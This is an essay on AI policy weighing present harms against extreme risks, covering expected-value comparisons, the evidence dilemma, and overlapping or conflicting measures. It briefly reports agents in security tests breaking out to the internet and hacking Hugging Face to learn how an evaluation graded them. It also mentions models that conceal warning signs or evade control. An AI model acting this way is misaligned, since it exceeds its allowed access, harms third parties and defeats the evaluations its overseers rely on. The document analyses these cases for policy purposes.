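| Chance of the event within five years | Chance with Programme B | Lives B saves per year | Lives A saves per year |
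|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 4.95% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 200 | 100 |

Programme A is better if the chance is below 5%, and Programme B is better if it is above. A's victims die sooner, but that doesn't change the calculation. Uncertainty about the chance isn't a reason to ignore B. Someone who thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should use the average, 5.5%, which puts B slightly ahead at 110 lives a year.

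B's effectiveness matters as much as the chance of the event. If B lowered the chance by a thousandth instead of a hundredth, it would save only 10 lives a year if the event had a 5% chance, and the event would need a 50% chance for B to match A. Public debate focuses on the probability of disaster, but people agree less about how much any particular measure would reduce it.

Timing does matter to the order of work in another way:

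latest safe start = earliest date of the danger − time needed to prepare

A harm that comes later can need attention first if the defence against it is slow to build. If an engineered pandemic could happen in 2031 and a good outbreak detection system takes four years to build, work has to begin in 2027. If the system takes only one year, the government can put everything into Programme A until 2030 and lose nothing. Brookings' advice to wait makes sense in that second case, particularly if research on today's models would be useless for later ones.

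### What the sum leaves out

Extinction differs from a million deaths because nobody would be left to recover. Müller and Spielkamp object to calculations that also count future generations, since multiplying even a 1% risk by an almost unlimited number of future people makes every present concern look trivial. But even a small risk of extinction can outweigh present harms when only people alive today are counted. If the event in the example killed all eight billion of them, Programme B would match Programme A at a probability of about 1 in 160,000. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial project gave a much higher estimate, a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 1 in 12,500 for each five-year period, and B would save about 1,280 lives a year.

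The stronger objection is about false precision. Müller and Spielkamp point out that probabilities of unprecedented events are personal judgements, not observed frequencies like those for coin flips. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 12,500 from one of 1 in a million by observation. B's claimed benefit has the same problem. If B lowered the risk by one part in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the estimate of 1,280 lives would fall to about 13. But people who set the numbers aside still have to decide, and calling superintelligence "remote" is also a personal judgement about probability.

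A government can also learn more from Programme A. After a year or two it can check whether deaths have fallen and change the programme if they haven't. With Programme B, the disaster probably won't happen in any given five years with or without the money, so useless work could continue for a long time before anyone noticed. The government therefore has good reason to look for early signs that an extreme-risk programme is working, such as whether outside testers can find faults that a company has missed. Early harms can also provide such signs, and Brookings thinks work on misalignment in today's models may offer clues to more distant dangers.

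Present victims may also have a claim that doesn't depend on how many lives a programme saves. Müller and Spielkamp argue that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. A court that awards damages to a girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her doesn't consider whether the money would save more lives if spent on research. But many of the duties to victims fall on whoever caused the harm. If companies and abusers pay, the state can enforce victims' rights without taking much from a programme against extreme risk. Victims whose harm has no identifiable culprit, such as graduates who can't find a first job, depend more on public money.

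If Kasirzadeh is right about accumulative risk, Programme A also achieves some of what Programme B is meant to achieve, so the simple comparison undervalues Programme A. Müller and Spielkamp similarly suspect that human rights violations could weaken democracies until they can't coordinate against a larger threat, but they acknowledge that the argument needs empirical research.

### The evidence dilemma

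The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments deciding whether to wait until the probabilities are clearer. Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but if capabilities jump suddenly, waiting could make it impossible to limit the damage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) brought the same dilemma into the debate about state law.

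The 2026 edition gives four sets of reasons why the evidence comes slowly or why governments fail to act on it:

- **Gaps in science.** Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do, and tests before release don't reliably show how it will behave in use.
- **Unequal information.** Companies know what went into a model and what went wrong during development, but often keep this private.
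- **Market failures.** Other people bear much of the harm, and a company that delays a product for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival.
- **Slow institutions.** Governments take a long time to adapt to changes in AI.

The dilemma is worst for extreme risks because conclusive evidence might not arrive until the disaster happens. It also applies to conventional harms. For example, Danish and American researchers still disagree about how much AI has reduced hiring of beginners. A government might train people for the wrong jobs if it starts a huge retraining scheme now, but waiting for researchers to agree might leave several years of graduates without help.

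Acting early is easier to justify when the measure is easy to undo. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards instead of waiting for proof. If the danger turned out to be small, they could relax the safeguards, though the models would refuse some questions in the meantime.

The 2025 edition describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. In the first, governments or companies agree in advance on a warning sign and how they will respond to it. This avoids burdensome action before there is a reason for it, but fails if models conceal the sign or it appears too late. The second requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release. This protects people even when nobody has proved a danger, but it may block harmless products and depends on safety assessments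 that METR has found far from conclusive.

Two proposals in Congress show what can go wrong on each side. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) argues that the bill is broad enough to cover existing systems. If so, the country would face all the drawbacks of acting early. Casar has since made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

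The draft bill that Anthropic circulated has the opposite weakness. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. By the time officials could prove that, they might have little time left to act on the order.

### Measures that serve both aims

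A government that can't decide which harms come first can begin with measures that help against both.

| Measure | Use against conventional harm | Use against extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | finding products that hurt people | early signs of models that evade control |
| Outside testing | finding dangerous advice and weak safeguards | finding dangerous capabilities and hidden misbehaviour |
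| Cyber defence | fewer thefts and hospital shutdowns | fewer openings for an escaped AI system |
| Biological defence | containing smaller outbreaks | preventing mass death from an engineered virus |
| Retraining and income support | help for people who lose work | little direct use |
| Limits on training | little direct use, though they may slow job losses | more time to develop safeguards |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that rival companies and countries share incident reports because they all benefit, much as competing aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data. It also argues that managing the cyberthreats that followed Claude Mythos Preview will help people prepare for the next generation of threats. A hospital that learns to install security fixes quickly in 2027 will still know how to do it when attackers have better models.

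The break-ins during security tests are another case where the two aims coincide. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They look for a middle ground between security specialists and people in AI safety. Both groups can support better isolation of test systems without agreeing about superintelligence. It would protect companies like Hugging Face now and make it harder for a more capable model to escape later.

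A measure that could reduce both conventional harms and extreme risks doesn't always do so. The narrow reporting rules in California and New York, for example, don't cover most bad advice from chatbots. A team that looks for sabotage by AI agents may have nobody qualified to judge how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager, so the two kinds of testing can compete for money even under one law. Governments get both benefits only if they write the rules broadly enough and pay for both kinds of expertise.

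Some conventional harms may not need new legislation. Fraud, for example, is still illegal when the caller's voice is fake. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why lawmakers are panicking when they could use existing laws, and suspect that the calls for a slowdown have more to do with the companies' finances than with safety. Where existing laws are enough, enforcing them takes money for investigators but very little of Congress's time, which leaves more time for dangers that current law doesn't cover.

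The main reason for retraining and income support is to help workers, although they might also calm the kind of backlash that Barak fears. The case for limiting training depends almost entirely on extreme risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that safe development needs such *capability restraint*, along with progress in safety and good evaluation of risk. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Better evaluation would also help against failures and abuse, but a limit on the largest models would not stop a scammer from using a small one.

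### Measures that conflict

The sharpest conflict is over who may use the most capable models. If only a few approved organisations have them, criminals will find it harder to get help with an attack, but hospitals and small firms will also find it harder to defend themselves, and the approved organisations will gain power over everyone else. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak worries about measures that would reserve advanced AI for "the blessed few", reduce competition between its providers or hand more control to a supposedly good AI. He thinks a future in which a small unelected group controls humanity would be bad even if everybody were well off. He still accepts some restrictions for safety and thinks neither extreme is likely to end well.

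Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI's capabilities spread widely, partly because defending critical infrastructure takes broad access. This argument about defence is a good one in cybersecurity, where thousands of organisations each have to fix their own computers, but it is weaker in biology, where a hospital with an excellent AI model still can't make a vaccine overnight.

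Critics of the pacing proposals have pointed out that agreements to slow down involve a similar trade-off. An agreement that gives researchers time to make the next models safe may look to customers like competitors getting together to withhold a better product.

A national law on extreme risk could also weaken protection against conventional harms. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, though the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a final version overrode only duplicate rules about catastrophic risk, people would lose little. If it also overrode state rules on chatbots or hiring software, they would lose existing protection in exchange for protection against something that may never happen.

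A partial compromise on access is to restrict what people can do with a model instead of who can use it. A company could let every hospital use its best model to find and fix flaws while blocking questions about making viruses more dangerous. But this works only while the company runs the model on its own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can't recall an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A government can lift an access restriction that proves too strict, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. This difference favours caution before releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities. It is a weaker reason to restrict other models, because the power that a few companies gain from restricted access may also be hard to take back.
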